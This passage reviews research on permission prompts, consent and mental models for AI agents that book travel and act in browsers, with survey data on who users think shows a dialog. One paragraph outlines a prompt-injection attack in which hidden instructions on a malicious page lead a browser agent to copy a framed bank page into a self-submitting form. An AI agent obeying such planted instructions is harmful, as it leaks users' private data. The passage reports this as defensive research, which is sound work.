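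*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives an example of a user approving more than the prompt shows. An assistant asks to send one email, and the user chooses "Always Allow" to avoid seeing the same dialog again. The system then stores a rule for the email tool that allows every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment.

How finely a user can control an action also depends on how the agent performs it. Claude Code and the code editor Cursor have fairly detailed permissions for their built-in functions, but according to *Options, Not Clicks* they offer only "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" when an outside service supplies the same function through the Model Context Protocol. Users have little reason to expect this difference, since the task looks the same from the chat window.

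One click may also have to cover several decisions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a record that an agent reads, sends to an outside processor and then shares with another agent for review, and each step needs its own authorisation. Similarly, an assistant might read a passport number from a stored document, disclose it to a travel service and let that service pass it to the airline. A person who clicks "Book" may be thinking only of the last step.

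A fixed rule for everyone doesn't solve this. Michael and Roesner imagine a product that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. It would hinder someone who uses a small specialist agency, and would still disclose too much for someone who never wants an agent to send the number.

One review covered 21 research proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, for permissions that individual users can set or influence. Twelve try to reduce the work for users, for instance by predicting permissions from the request or accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven define permissions in a formal way that software can check, and twelve enforce them without leaving the decision to a language model. No proposal fully does all three.

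Researchers have given withdrawal less attention, and only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner think commercial products handle withdrawal better, but Wang and colleagues found that only two of their 21 production systems supported narrowing an agent's scope at all. The two studies covered different products and may have counted different things. Users can easily find and change a Gmail connector's settings, but permissions that build up over a long session are harder to see, and few products list them.

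### Purchases, sign-ins and sensitive sites

An agent in a browser can do much of what its user can do there, so the makers' documents specify when a person should take part. Google's sample instruction, for example, has the agent stop before "Confirm Purchase". OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes a similar stop for plugins used for financial transactions such as trades. Installing the plugin, authorising it with the financial provider, confirming a transaction and executing it are separate steps. The person confirms the transaction in ChatGPT, and the provider then executes it.

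When an action needs approval during a voice conversation, OpenAI directs people to on-screen controls. This is sensible because a spoken "yes" could answer the wrong question or come from someone else in the room, and the screen can show the amount and the recipient. On-screen approval is less convenient for people who are using voice because they are driving or can't see the screen.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* recommends signing in through "takeover mode", in which the person takes control of the agent's browser and types the sensitive details directly, and advises against putting passwords in chat messages. It suggests thinking about what data a sensitive site holds before logging in through the agent, and logging out afterwards. It also warns against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." This warning resembles the theoretical case for bounded tasks, but people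 have to remember it before they start, whereas a permission prompt appears when the decision comes up.

An assistant that asks permission only before purchases and sign-ins can still do harm by reading pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in late January and early February 2026. The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops one website from reading another's pages, but an agent that can see the whole window may be able to carry information between them.

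In the researchers' attack, a malicious page loads a second site, such as a bank, in a frame and includes hidden instructions for the agent. The user asks only for a summary of the page, but the agent also reads the bank's content and types it into a form on the malicious page. The form then submits itself. The researchers carried out the full attack on Atlas in its agent mode. They found the conditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, but an attacker would still have to get the hidden instructions past those agents' defences.

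This attack involves no purchase or sign-in, so an agent that asks only at those points would never prompt the user. As with the passport number, the agent would have to ask before typing, and tell the user in the prompt that the text includes information from the bank.

### A form in the assistant or a link to a page

The choice of surface matters more when an outside service needs information from the person. The Model Context Protocol lets the service ask a question such as "Window or aisle?" through a form in the assistant's app, but requires it to collect passwords, payment details and other secrets on a web page.

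If a service could ask for a card number in the form, the app might save the number in the conversation history or send it to the model, and a later attack could then get the model to repeat it.

A separate page protects the number only if the assistant can't read that page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that an agentic browser may be able to read text the person types into a masked field, such as a password. If the person opens the service's page in such a browser while the agent is active, the number may still reach the assistant. Users can't be expected to know which browser windows the agent can read.

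A person may be unable to tell an unexpected link from phishing. Agreeing to open the link authorises only that, so the page must still explain what the service is requesting and let the person refuse.

The protocol specifies where a service may ask for a secret, but largely leaves open when the assistant must ask permission to act. *Options, Not Clicks* notes that the protocol deliberately leaves authorisation to the assistant's app. Two assistants could both follow the protocol when connecting to the same travel service, but differ in whether they show the person anything before booking.

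### Tying an approval to 243 euros

An ordinary OAuth scope for booking flights covers the ticket whether it costs 243 euros or 268 euros. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) gives a similar example from banking. A scope can permit "transfer" but can't limit the agent to "transfer $100 to Bob", so the agent can change the amount or the recipient, and the grant gives the bank no basis for refusing.

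Rich Authorization Requests is an OAuth extension that lets an app specify the details of the action it wants to take. The assistant's app could request authority to buy a named flight from the airline for 243 euros. The provider would show those details to the person and attach them to the grant, and the booking service could then check the purchase against them. If the fare rose to 268 euros, the purchase would no longer match, and the app would need a new authorisation. This addresses part of what Chen and colleagues want for high-impact actions, if the provider and the booking service both support the extension and check the details.

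European payment rules have a similar requirement. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, when a person approves an online payment with strong authentication (typically a phone plus a fingerprint or a code), the payment provider must make them aware of the amount and the payee. The approval produces an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee. If the person's bank displays "243 euros to the airline" and they approve, the airline can't use that approval to take 268 euros. It has to seek a new approval, and the bank's request would show the higher price.

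Some payments are exempt, including some that the provider judges to be low-risk, and these may go through without the bank asking the person anything. The bank's request appears on a separate surface, usually the bank's app. This can help because the bank shows the amount it will charge, regardless of what the assistant wrote in the chat.

Naming every detail works well for one flight but less well for a long task. Sharma and colleagues object that if each call needs its own detailed authorisation, the person must again confirm every step. Some values also aren't known in advance. In their example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account, but the request can't include the amount until Citi supplies the balance.

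Their alternative treats the user's task as the authorisation. Each service receives the user's request, and a language model translates it once into a rule for the calls the service should expect. For example, if the Citi balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but not one of $101. The services sign the values they supply, so the agent can't alter them. A call that doesn't fit the rule triggers an explicit question to the user.

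Sharma and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 malicious calls, in which they changed amounts, substituted tools or skipped conditions. The system accepted all the tasks and blocked all the malicious calls. The result is less conclusive because they built the benchmark themselves and assume that users give unambiguous instructions and review them carefully. Alice's request for a flight "for under $250" was ambiguous because it didn't say whether taxes counted. They also treat a price that changes during a transaction as a business dispute outside their system's scope.

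The table compares what each approach would do if the service enforced it and no exemption applied.

| What the system stores | Fare of 243 euros | Fare of 248 euros | Fare of 268 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary scope for booking flights | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| A Rich Authorization Request for 243 euros | Goes ahead | Needs a new approval | Needs a new approval |
| A bank approval for 243 euros to the airline | Goes ahead | Needs a new approval | Needs a new approval |
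| A rule from the instruction "under 250 euros" | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Needs a new approval |

A designer could reconcile the price on the card with the limit in the instruction by asking the person to approve "this flight, up to 250 euros". A small rise in the fare would then not need a second prompt.

None of these checks can confirm that the person wanted the flight. *The Authority Problem*, an article by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, observes that showing a linked account acted doesn't prove that its owner intended the particular transaction. Suppose the agent has picked the wrong Friday. The bank's request shows 243 euros and the airline's name, both correct, and the person approves. To catch the mistake they need to see the date, which the payment rules don't require the bank to show, so it has to appear on the assistant's card or the airline's page.

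## Surveys of whether people know who is asking

The person buying the Lisbon ticket can use the bank's payment request to check the assistant only if they realise the request comes from the bank. Harbach and Johnson (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 people for *Who am I Talking to?*, showing them pictures of ordinary dialogs and asking who was behind each one. In their main survey, people answered correctly a little over half the time. Both researchers work at Google, which makes the browser in that survey.

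### Three facets of attribution

Harbach and Johnson divide attribution into three facets: who shows a part of the interface, who caused it to appear, and where the person can change their answer later. In the Lisbon errand, the calendar provider shows the page listing the scopes, the assistant's app caused it to appear, and the person can withdraw the grant in their account settings at the provider.

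Who people think is asking affects whether they expect a refusal to work. Suppose a phone shows a prompt to let a photo app use the camera. Someone who thinks the prompt comes from the app may see it as a courtesy and doubt that refusing would stop the app. Someone who knows it comes from the operating system can see it as a check on the app, because the system will block the camera if they refuse. Meaningful consent requires being able to refuse, and a person who thinks refusing is useless may not try.

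Knowing who caused a request helps people judge whether it makes sense and who will get the data. A request from a calendar page deserves a different answer if their own assistant opened the page a minute ago than if an unknown site opened it. People also need to know where to change their answer in case they later want to withdraw permission.

All three facets contribute to a person's mental model, the working idea they use to predict what a system will do. People can get one facet right and another wrong.

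### The browser survey

In July 2024 the polling company Ipsos recruited 4,400 US adults who used Chrome at least once a week on a Windows computer or an Android phone. The desktop group had 2,376 people and the phone group had 2,024. Ipsos didn't tell them that Google was the client.

Harbach and Johnson prepared screenshots of 36 desktop surfaces and 25 phone surfaces. Most were parts of Chrome, such as its location prompts and its offers to save a password. For comparison, they added everyday items like the address bar and a few items that Chrome doesn't draw, including a shop's own search box. Each person saw four screenshots, usually with a short story about visiting the website of Best Buy, a US electronics retailer. A red dotted line marked the relevant area, and people had to wait ten seconds before moving on.

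Respondents then answered the question "who is responsible for what you see in the highlighted area?" The options included Chrome, the website, the operating system, the internet provider and "I don't know". Desktop users could also choose a browser extension, and phone users the phone's manufacturer. Respondents were told to ignore why the item had appeared, so this survey covers only who shows it.

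People chose a correct answer 55% of the time on desktop and 53% on phones. They did best with offers to save a password, which 82% on desktop and 88% on phones attributed correctly. They did far worse with permission prompts. For Chrome's current location prompt on desktop, 33% chose Chrome and 50% chose the website. On phones, only 16% recognised Android's location prompt, and 59% thought it was Chrome's, an understandable mistake because Chrome was the app requesting the location.

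The overall percentages depend heavily on which screenshots the researchers included. With only location prompts, the figure would have been around a third. The scoring also made some items easier. For password surfaces, the researchers accepted either Chrome or "Google Password Manager" as the answer. Only 27% of desktop users chose Chrome for the offer to save a password.

### What went with correct answers

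To find out which features mattered, Harbach and Johnson fitted a generalised linear mixed model for each type of device. This is a regression that can handle right-or-wrong answers and allows for some people being better at the task than others, which it needs to do because each person gave four answers. In outline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁(familiarity) + b₂(brand cue) + b₃(information shown) + b₄(user action) + b₅(position) + u

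Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer and *u* is the individual's own tendency to answer correctly. The results are odds ratios, so a value above 1 is associated with more correct answers and a value below 1 with fewer.

| Feature of the surface | Compared with | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely familiar to the person | Less familiar | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| Chrome logo | No brand cue | 1.38 | 1.25 (not significant) |
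| Google logo | No brand cue | 2.27 | 6.51 |
| Illustration in Google's style | No brand cue | 1.73 | 6.30 |
| Person's own data | No data or site name | 1.09 (not significant) | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Website's name only | No data or site name | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Appears after a user action | Appears by itself | 0.84 | 1.71 |
| Slight overlap with the address bar | No overlap | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Larger overlap with the address bar | No overlap | 1.51 | 3.29 |

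On desktop, a typical person has a 42% chance (odds of 0.71) of answering correctly about a surface with none of these features. The chance rises to 60% (odds of 1.48) if the surface is familiar, and falls to 19% (odds of 0.24) if it is unfamiliar and shows the website's name.

The model probably makes these effects look more certain than they are, because it accounts for differences between people but not for the many differences between dialogs. There were thousands of answers but only 36 desktop dialogs to compare.

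Familiarity was the most consistent predictor of correct attribution, associated with an increase of about 15 percentage points on both kinds of device. But people can apparently answer the same prompt for years without learning who shows it. Chrome's older location prompt was the most familiar surface in the phone group, with 79% calling it very or extremely familiar, yet only 26% attributed it correctly.

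The best evidence on logos comes from two sign-in prompts that Chrome drew, one for Google accounts with Google's logo and one for Apple accounts with Apple's. On desktop, 69% of respondents correctly attributed the Google prompt to Chrome, but only 37% did so for the Apple prompt. The gap was almost the same on phones. The logo identified the account provider, so it helped only because Google also makes Chrome. People seem to attribute a dialog to the logo's owner, regardless of which software drew the dialog.

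The large figure for illustrations on phones is much weaker evidence. All the illustrated phone surfaces were about passwords or passkeys, where "Google Password Manager" also counted as a correct answer, so the illustrations may have contributed little to the figure.

Harbach and Johnson suggest that seeing one's own data, such as an email address, helped slightly, but the effect was not significant in their model. People made many more mistakes when they saw the website's name, perhaps because a prompt like "bestbuy.com wants to know your location" makes Best Buy the obvious answer. Most of the surfaces with only a site name were permission prompts, so the name may not be the cause. Either way, designers can't simply remove it, because people need to know who will receive their location.

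Surfaces that appeared after a user action did better on phones and slightly worse on desktop, so a designer can't conclude much from that.

### The trusted boundary

The result for position is relevant to an old rule in browser design. A website can draw anything in its own page area, including a convincing copy of a browser dialog, but it can't draw over the browser's strip at the top of the window, which holds the tabs and the address bar. *The Line of Death* (Lawrence, 2017) describes the rule that people can trust only what is above the line between the two areas. Most dialogs don't fit in the strip, so browsers let them hang down from it, and the overlap shows that the page can't have drawn them.

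The worry behind the rule goes back at least to *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (2005), in which Ye, Smith and Anthony showed that a malicious server could fake the signs of a secure connection, including the site's certificate. They proposed a "trusted path" from the browser to the user, a channel that a website couldn't imitate.

Lawrence points out many exceptions to the rule. A site's owner chooses the icon and title on its tab, which is above the line, and can register a misleading address such as paypal-account.com. The browser's strip disappears in full-screen mode, and phones have little room for one. A page can even display a picture of an entire browser window, including the address bar. Lawrence recalls that the security department of a large financial company circulated a screenshot of such a fake, and nobody noticed the fake window, even though it was in the style of a different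 version of Windows from the real one around it.

Harbach and Johnson's overall model does give some credit to position, but the raw difference on desktop was tiny. Surfaces with a slight overlap scored 3 points higher than those with none, and surfaces with a larger overlap scored no higher. Those dialogs also differed in many other ways. The better test used the same location prompt in different places:

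- With its usual slight overlap, 33% attributed it to Chrome.
- With a larger overlap, 29% did.
- A few pixels lower, with no overlap, 25% did.
- In the middle of a greyed-out page, after the person had clicked a location button, 37% did.

None of these differences was significant, and a prompt well below the boundary scored highest. Each version had only about 200 answers, so the survey could have missed a real difference of several points. The overlap may help a little, but about two-thirds of people still got the usual version wrong. They weren't much surer of the boundary itself, since only 57% of desktop users attributed the address bar to Chrome, although some of those who chose the website may have been thinking of the address shown in the bar.

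So the boundary is a poor guide for users, but it remains useful to engineers because a page still can't draw above it. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* keeps the rule that trustworthy dialogs should touch or overlap the boundary, but acknowledges that users don't understand it well and that familiarity and visual cues matter more. It lists account names among those cues, which Harbach and Johnson's results don't support.

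According to the same guidance, a copied permission prompt may do less harm than one would expect, because clicking "Allow" on it doesn't grant the permission. The more dangerous attack covers the site's name in a genuine prompt with another name, so that the person grants real access to the wrong site. Lawrence explains that copies are still useful to scammers because a site can't ask again once a person clicks "Block" on Chrome's real prompt. Some sites therefore show a fake prompt as often as they like and bring up the real one only after the person clicks "Allow" on the fake.

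### The phone survey and the "Security & privacy" label

Harbach and Johnson's other survey covered all three facets. In March 2024 they questioned 3,057 people in the US, the UK and India, leaving out anyone who worked in the tech industry. The respondents imagined opening a new shopping app for the first time and seeing a request to use the microphone. Each person saw one picture of a dialog, in the style of their own phone. These are the shares of correct answers for the ordinary version:

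| Question | Correct answer | Samsung | Other Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who put the request on your screen? | The device or its operating system | 62% | 55% | 62% |
| Who wants to use your microphone? | The app | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| Where would you go first to change your answer? | The phone's settings | 70% | 64% | 77% |

People were better at saying who wanted the microphone than who was showing the request. Harbach and Johnson think this is because people learn from everyday use which apps get access and where the settings are, but are never told who draws the dialog. The settings result is less impressive than it looks because the question had only two options, so guessing would have given 50%.

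Some Android users saw a version of the dialog with a shield icon and the words "Security & privacy" at the bottom. The researchers hoped this would mark the request as the phone's own, but it made no significant difference to who people thought was showing the dialog. On Samsung phones, 62% answered correctly without the addition and 61% with it. On other Android phones, the shares were 55% and 53%.

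Another version also had the sentence "Your device is showing you this permission request" above the picture. Although this sentence answers the question, only 57% of the non-Samsung group and 64% of the Samsung group got it right, and neither figure differed significantly from that for the ordinary version. Perhaps people didn't read the sentence, or perhaps they interpreted the question differently, since an app that triggers a request has, in a sense, "put" it on the screen. The browser survey's instructions ruled out that interpretation, but the phone survey's question didn't, so the phone survey's figures may understate what people know.

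The sentence did have a practical benefit in the non-Samsung group, where the share who would look in the phone's settings rose from 64% to 75%. There was no such gain on Samsung phones. People saw the label for the first time, and only once, in a survey, so the result shows that a new label doesn't work straight away. A mark that appears consistently for years could do better.

### Honest dialogs and no decisions

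Both surveys used pictures of genuine dialogs, with small modifications for the experiments, so they don't measure how many people a deliberate imitation would fool. Harbach and Johnson reason that people who can't tell where a genuine dialog comes from will be easier to mislead with a fake one. That is plausible, but neither survey tested it.

The people surveyed also didn't make real decisions. A shopper who wrongly thinks that Best Buy drew the location prompt may refuse it just as readily as one who knows that Chrome did, and both refusals work. Someone can also identify the prompt correctly and still be deceived about its purpose. Chromium describes sites that tell visitors to "click allow to prove you are not a robot" just before the browser's real prompt appears. Records of what people click in Chrome can't alone show whether mistaken beliefs affect their decisions, because the records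 don't include what people believed.

The surveys support the narrower conclusion, which Harbach and Johnson also draw, that a safeguard is fragile if it depends on people recognising the browser's or phone's own dialogs. A large share of people don't recognise them even when nobody is trying to trick them.

### Assistants: the little direct evidence

The only AI feature in the surveys was "Help me write", a box that Chrome opens when someone right-clicks a text field and asks for help, in this case with a product review. Of the 204 people who saw it, 26% correctly chose Chrome, 34% chose the website and 21% said they didn't know, which was one of the worst results on desktop. But the feature was new to most of them, showed no logo and didn't ask permission for anything. The surveys didn't include a chat panel or a request from an agent.

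Another screenshot, which looked more like a chat panel, showed the sidebar that Chrome opens beside a page for a Google image search. For this screenshot, 62% gave an accepted answer and only 17% chose the website. A separate panel may therefore be easier to tell apart from the page, although this one also carried Google's logo.

People have trouble telling a voice assistant from the services behind it. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 237 people about Amazon's Alexa, which can run "skills" made by other companies. Participants heard recordings of conversations, some with Amazon's own functions and some with outside skills. All the skills used the same voice. In one recording, a bedtime-story skill asked for the user's name, which would go to the skill's developer as well as to Amazon. People often couldn't tell whose function they were hearing,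 even after the researchers had explained the difference.

Frequent Alexa users were more likely to attribute skills made by outside developers to Amazon. This seems to contradict Harbach and Johnson's result for familiarity, but both results are consistent if experience mainly teaches people to name the brand they know best. That answer was right for most of the Chrome screenshots but wrong for outside skills. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults with voice assistants, similarly found that participants thought of the assistant as a single entity, although apps from several developers spoke through it.

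### What this suggests for a chat panel (inference)

The rest of this section is inference, because none of these surveys tested a permission request in a chat panel. Parker (2025) describes such a panel in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. The assistant works in a window over a shop's page, lists its steps, and tries to pause before a payment so that the user can approve it or take over.

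Suppose a similar panel is open beside the airline's page, and a card in it reads, "FareFinder needs your passport number to book with the airline." FareFinder is an invented travel service connected to the assistant. It caused the card to appear, but the assistant's app drew the card and is holding the request until the person answers. The airline will receive the number, and the company that makes the assistant may also keep a copy, depending on how the app handles the answer. A person could reasonably name any of these four as the one asking.

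The card has to name FareFinder and the airline so that the person knows where the number is going. If the browser results carry over, some people will see those names and think FareFinder or the airline drew the card, and FareFinder's logo would make this more likely. Leaving the names off would recreate the problem with Alexa, where everything seems to come from the assistant. Stating each role in words would be safer, for example "Your assistant is asking because FareFinder requested this." Some people may still misunderstand, since many in the phone survey had the answer in front of them and got the question wrong.

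Finding the right settings will probably be harder with an assistant than on a phone. People in the phone survey had two places to choose from, and between a quarter and a third chose the wrong one. After a booking, the person might have to choose among the assistant's settings, an account at FareFinder and an account at the airline. A link on the card to the right page would help.

Within a single assistant, too, the app enforces some requests for permission and leaves others to the model. Clicking "Reject" on a confirmation card stops a booking that the app is holding, but answering "no" to a question the model wrote in the chat may not. Most people would say that "the assistant" asked in both cases. A survey like Harbach and Johnson's would probably count that answer as correct, even if the person didn't know whether the app would enforce their refusal.

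## User studies of chat and web-page interaction

Where a permission request appears may affect whether people expect a refusal to be enforced. No published study seems to have tested this by showing one group a request in a chat window and another group the same request on a web page, then asking both what they think "Allow" and "Deny" will do. The available evidence is indirect and comes from research on consent forms and on people working with agents, and from interviews about where people think their data goes.

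A direct test would keep the prompt's wording fixed and change only whether it appears in the chat or on a web page. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used this kind of control for a different question, showing everyone the same descriptions of 18 actions but varying which ones led to a prompt. For the Lisbon errand, some people could see "Let your assistant add events to your calendar?" on a card in the chat and others on the calendar provider's page. The study would probably need mock-ups, because a real provider's page grants a token and a real chat card usually approves one call.

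### Consent forms delivered by a chatbot

The closest comparison is a study of consent to take part in research. In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) studied 238 people who took an online survey about problematic social media use. Some read an ordinary consent form on a page. Others went through the form with a chatbot called Rumi, which presented one section at a time, answered questions and recorded whether they agreed.

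People who used the chatbot remembered and understood more of the form. They also felt on more equal terms with the researchers, which could make it easier to refuse but doesn't show that they refused more often.

Xiao and colleagues tested the chatbot as a whole, so their results don't establish that chat is the better surface for permission prompts. The benefit could come from splitting up the text, answering questions or slowing people down, and a web page could do some of that too. Consent forms are also long, and people skip them. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, 65% of people spent less than 30 seconds on a form of more than 800 words. People have much less text to skip on a card such as "Buy this flight for 268 euros?"

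Rumi also explained a study that other people had designed, whereas an assistant that answers questions about its own request may repeat the mistake that led to it. If it has misread "Friday" and chosen the wrong week, it may confidently confirm the wrong date.

*Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* compared a scripted chatbot with a conversation with trained staff. The chatbot took less time, and the number of people who agreed didn't differ significantly. Most people passed a quiz on what they had agreed to. Because the study didn't compare the chatbot with a web page, it provides little evidence about which of those two to use.

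### An assistant beside ordinary pages

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, built an application for managing posts, users and their roles through web pages or a chat assistant, and had 73 undergraduates carry out 16 tasks in it. Twenty-three students had only the pages. Another 25 could use the pages, the assistant or both, and the other 25 were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible but could still use the pages. The assistant and the pages worked on the same data, so deleting a user had the same effect either way.

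Students clicked less when they had the assistant, but the differences in time weren't significant. Those with only the pages averaged about 10 clicks and 48 seconds per task, compared with 8 clicks and 52 seconds for those who could use either, and 6 clicks and 47 seconds for those told to prefer the assistant.

Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but found no clear sign of this. Students averaged 0.39 chat turns per task for reading a record, 0.39 for deleting one, 0.35 for creating one and 0.25 for updating one, and these differences weren't significant. About half of the variation in chat use came from differences between people, and some students hardly used the assistant even when told to prefer it.

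This doesn't show that people are careless about deletion. The researchers counted messages, not delegated tasks, so a student who asked two careful questions before deleting a record would raise the average for deletion. The records weren't the students' own. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of the type of operation is hard to separate from that of practice or tiredness. The researchers call the result inconclusive. Still, the result gives designers no reason to assume that people will switch to the ordinary page when the stakes are high. Dizon and colleagues recommend that the assistant's confirmations, previews and ways to undo an action be at least as strong as those on the pages.

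The saved clicks also matter for consent because those steps give people a chance to notice mistakes. To delete a user through the pages, a student has to find the user and open the right part of the application, and may notice along the way that it is the wrong person. One message to the assistant replaces those steps. This application opened the relevant page after the assistant had acted, which helped people check the result but was too late to prevent a mistake. Similarly, a person booking a flight through chat may see only what the card includes, whereas the airline's site shows the date and baggage rules several times before payment.

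Commercial agents create a different difficulty, because they produce so much text. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, asked 31 people to think aloud while using OpenAI's Operator and another agent called Manus. They based the tasks on a review of how companies marketed 102 agents. Most people completed the tasks, which the researchers had kept simple, and were generally impressed. But the researchers identified five barriers:

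- The agents' abilities didn't match people's mental models of them.
- The agents operated as if people already trusted them, without first giving them grounds to.
- The agents didn't adapt to the different ways people like to work with others.
- The agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication.
- The agents had too little information about their own abilities and limits to work well with people.

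Two of these findings bear fairly directly on permission prompts, though none is about them. A person who doesn't know what an agent can do will struggle to judge what "Allow" covers. And a request in the chat competes for attention with everything else the agent has written, whereas a provider's authorisation page is usually the only thing on the screen. The second point favours the page, while the consent-form study favours chat. Neither study tested chat and web pages with a request about as short as an ordinary prompt.

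### What people wanted an agent to ask

People's expectations of an agent are easier to study if the agent behaves predictably. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Apple, used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine. Their 20 participants, all employees of a large technology company, typed commands into a chat window and watched a cursor carry them out on a holiday-rental or shopping site. A researcher in another room controlled the cursor.

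Each participant worked through six tasks. In one the instruction was ambiguous, in another the "agent" got stuck, and in another it chose the wrong option. Two tasks carried risks because one involved a purchase and the other involved contacting someone. Participants saw the chat and the website side by side, but the researchers didn't compare permission requests in the two places.

Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, but they disagreed about the steps before that. One wanted it to log in, add the payment method and stop only before the final click. Another wanted the plan to highlight logins, new accounts, changes to personal information and payments so that they could approve them. A product that asks only before "Confirm Purchase" would suit the first participant but would let the agent log in without the approval the second wanted.

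Both the amount at stake and familiarity with the task affected how much oversight participants wanted. One participant thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over a larger purchase. Another wanted the agent to go step by step when registering a bus card, even though the stakes were low, because they had never done it before and wouldn't know whether the agent was doing it correctly.

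Several participants said they wouldn't watch the agent all the time, because using it would then save little effort. One pointed out that the "interrupt" button was "definitely not enough" if nobody was looking at the screen. The ten-minute warning sent to a switched-off phone also fails because nobody sees it.

This is good evidence that such expectations exist, but poor evidence of how common they are. The participants all worked for one company and already knew something about agents. They described what they wanted in a staged task, which may differ from what they would click after seeing many prompts in a day. Cheng and colleagues also report most of the views as individual remarks, without saying how many participants shared them.

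### Who people think holds their data

When an assistant uses an outside service, people have to work out which companies receive their details. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States. Each person tried to book a New York hotel with Google's Gemini, which used Google Hotels, and with ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia. They entered invented personal details, stopped before submitting the booking, and then drew a diagram of where they thought the information had gone.

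The researchers found four mental models in the drawings, named after the role people gave the chatbot.

| Role of the chatbot | Where people thought their details went | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot actively handles the booking and passes details to its parent company | 4 people | None |
| Medium | The chatbot is a window onto its parent company, which deals with the booking service | 4 people | None |
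| Representation | The chatbot and its parent company are the same thing | 4 people | None |
| Agent | The chatbot passes details straight to the booking service | 9 people | All 21 |

In the "agent" model, all 21 people thought of ChatGPT as passing details to Expedia and left its parent company, OpenAI, out of the flow. Twenty people had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT.

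Wang and colleagues think the Expedia icon helped because it showed people that another company was involved. Gemini also displayed a Google Hotels icon, but most people either missed it or saw it as part of Google. If they are right, the Expedia icon made it clearer that Expedia received people's details, but not that OpenAI did too. This complicates consent, because a person who later wants to delete the details may go to Expedia and not think to check what OpenAI has kept.

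The icon may not be the only cause, however. ChatGPT couldn't complete a hotel booking at the time and sent people to Expedia to finish it, while Gemini appeared to make the booking itself. People also had strong opinions about Google, and one said he wouldn't give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy. An experiment would have to change only the icon to isolate its effect.

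A person's mental model also doesn't necessarily predict what they want to be told. Most participants wanted a privacy notice before the chatbot collected booking details, and the researchers found no strong correlation between participants' preferences about notices and the four mental models. The researchers also consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate.

### Three candidate mental models of a request

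The interviews with Gemini and ChatGPT users are about the flow of data, and the Wizard-of-Oz study is about control of an agent. Together they suggest three ideas that people may bring to a permission prompt. No researcher has tested the three in combination, and the expectations in the table are inferences.

| How the person sees the request | What "Allow" would mean | What "Deny" would mean |
|---|---|---|
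| The assistant is a partner checking that it has understood | "Yes, that's what I meant. Carry on." | "No, that's wrong. Change it and ask me again." |
| The page sets out the website's own terms | "I accept this site's conditions so that I can use it." | "I don't accept them", perhaps at the cost of using the site |
| The browser or system dialog is a guard | "Let this app use my microphone." | "Keep it out, whatever it tries to do." |

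One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to see the agent's plan as "a way of checking that I was correctly understood." Another said that if the agent asked before spending money, that would show it had "some logic" about where it used their information. People who interrupted the agent commonly wanted to correct it with a new command. For instance, when it got stuck looking for a yellow product, one participant wanted to tell it to forget the colour and move on.

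Someone who thinks this way and rejects the ticket at 268 euros may expect the assistant to look for a cheaper one. If the application ends the task instead, they will be puzzled but no worse off. A mistaken "Allow" could cost them money, because they may think they are confirming that the assistant has found the right flight and expect another question before it pays.

The participants were talking about plans and clarifying questions, though, and the researchers don't report asking what a button marked "Allow" would do. The claim that a chat window encourages this idea more than a web page does is also conjecture, since a plan on a web page might seem just as much like a partner's question.

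In the hotel interviews, one participant said that when she followed the link to Expedia, she left ChatGPT and was "just interacting with Expedia". Another said that he knew what was happening when he enabled cookies but that Gemini was a black box. Both remarks suggest that people are familiar with the idea of dealing with a single website over how it uses their data. Many people in the browser survey attributed Chrome's location prompt to the website, and they may have had a similar idea in mind.

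People who think an OAuth page contains the provider's terms would misunderstand the choice, because clicking "Allow" gives the assistant's app access to their data. They may click "Allow" because they already trust the provider with their calendar. They may also hesitate to click "Deny" for fear of losing the calendar, although denying access would only prevent the assistant from using it.

The evidence is weakest here. The first participant was talking about a booking site and the second about cookies, and the study's booking tasks didn't test an authorisation page. Neither remark was about what would happen after refusing. A study could settle this cheaply by showing people an ordinary OAuth page and asking what they could still do after clicking "Deny".

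Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted limits that would hold whatever the agent did, which an operating-system dialog can provide. One compared these limits to a phone app's requests for access to folders and contacts. Another didn't want the agent to turn on a microphone "without my additional explicit authorization", and a third wanted to bar it from a health app entirely.

But these participants were asking for a safeguard rather than reacting to one. The participant who mentioned the microphone didn't say whether the browser, the operating system or the agent's own app should ask for permission. Harbach and Johnson's surveys suggest that many people wouldn't recognise a browser's dialog as coming from the browser. They might also think a card in the chat has the same power to block an action, even if only an instruction to the model enforces it.

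A permission prompt that works can also protect less than its users expect. If someone clicks "Deny" when the browser asks to share their location with a hotel site, the browser won't supply the location, but an agent that knows their home address could still type it into the site's form. The person may have meant to keep the site from getting that information at all.

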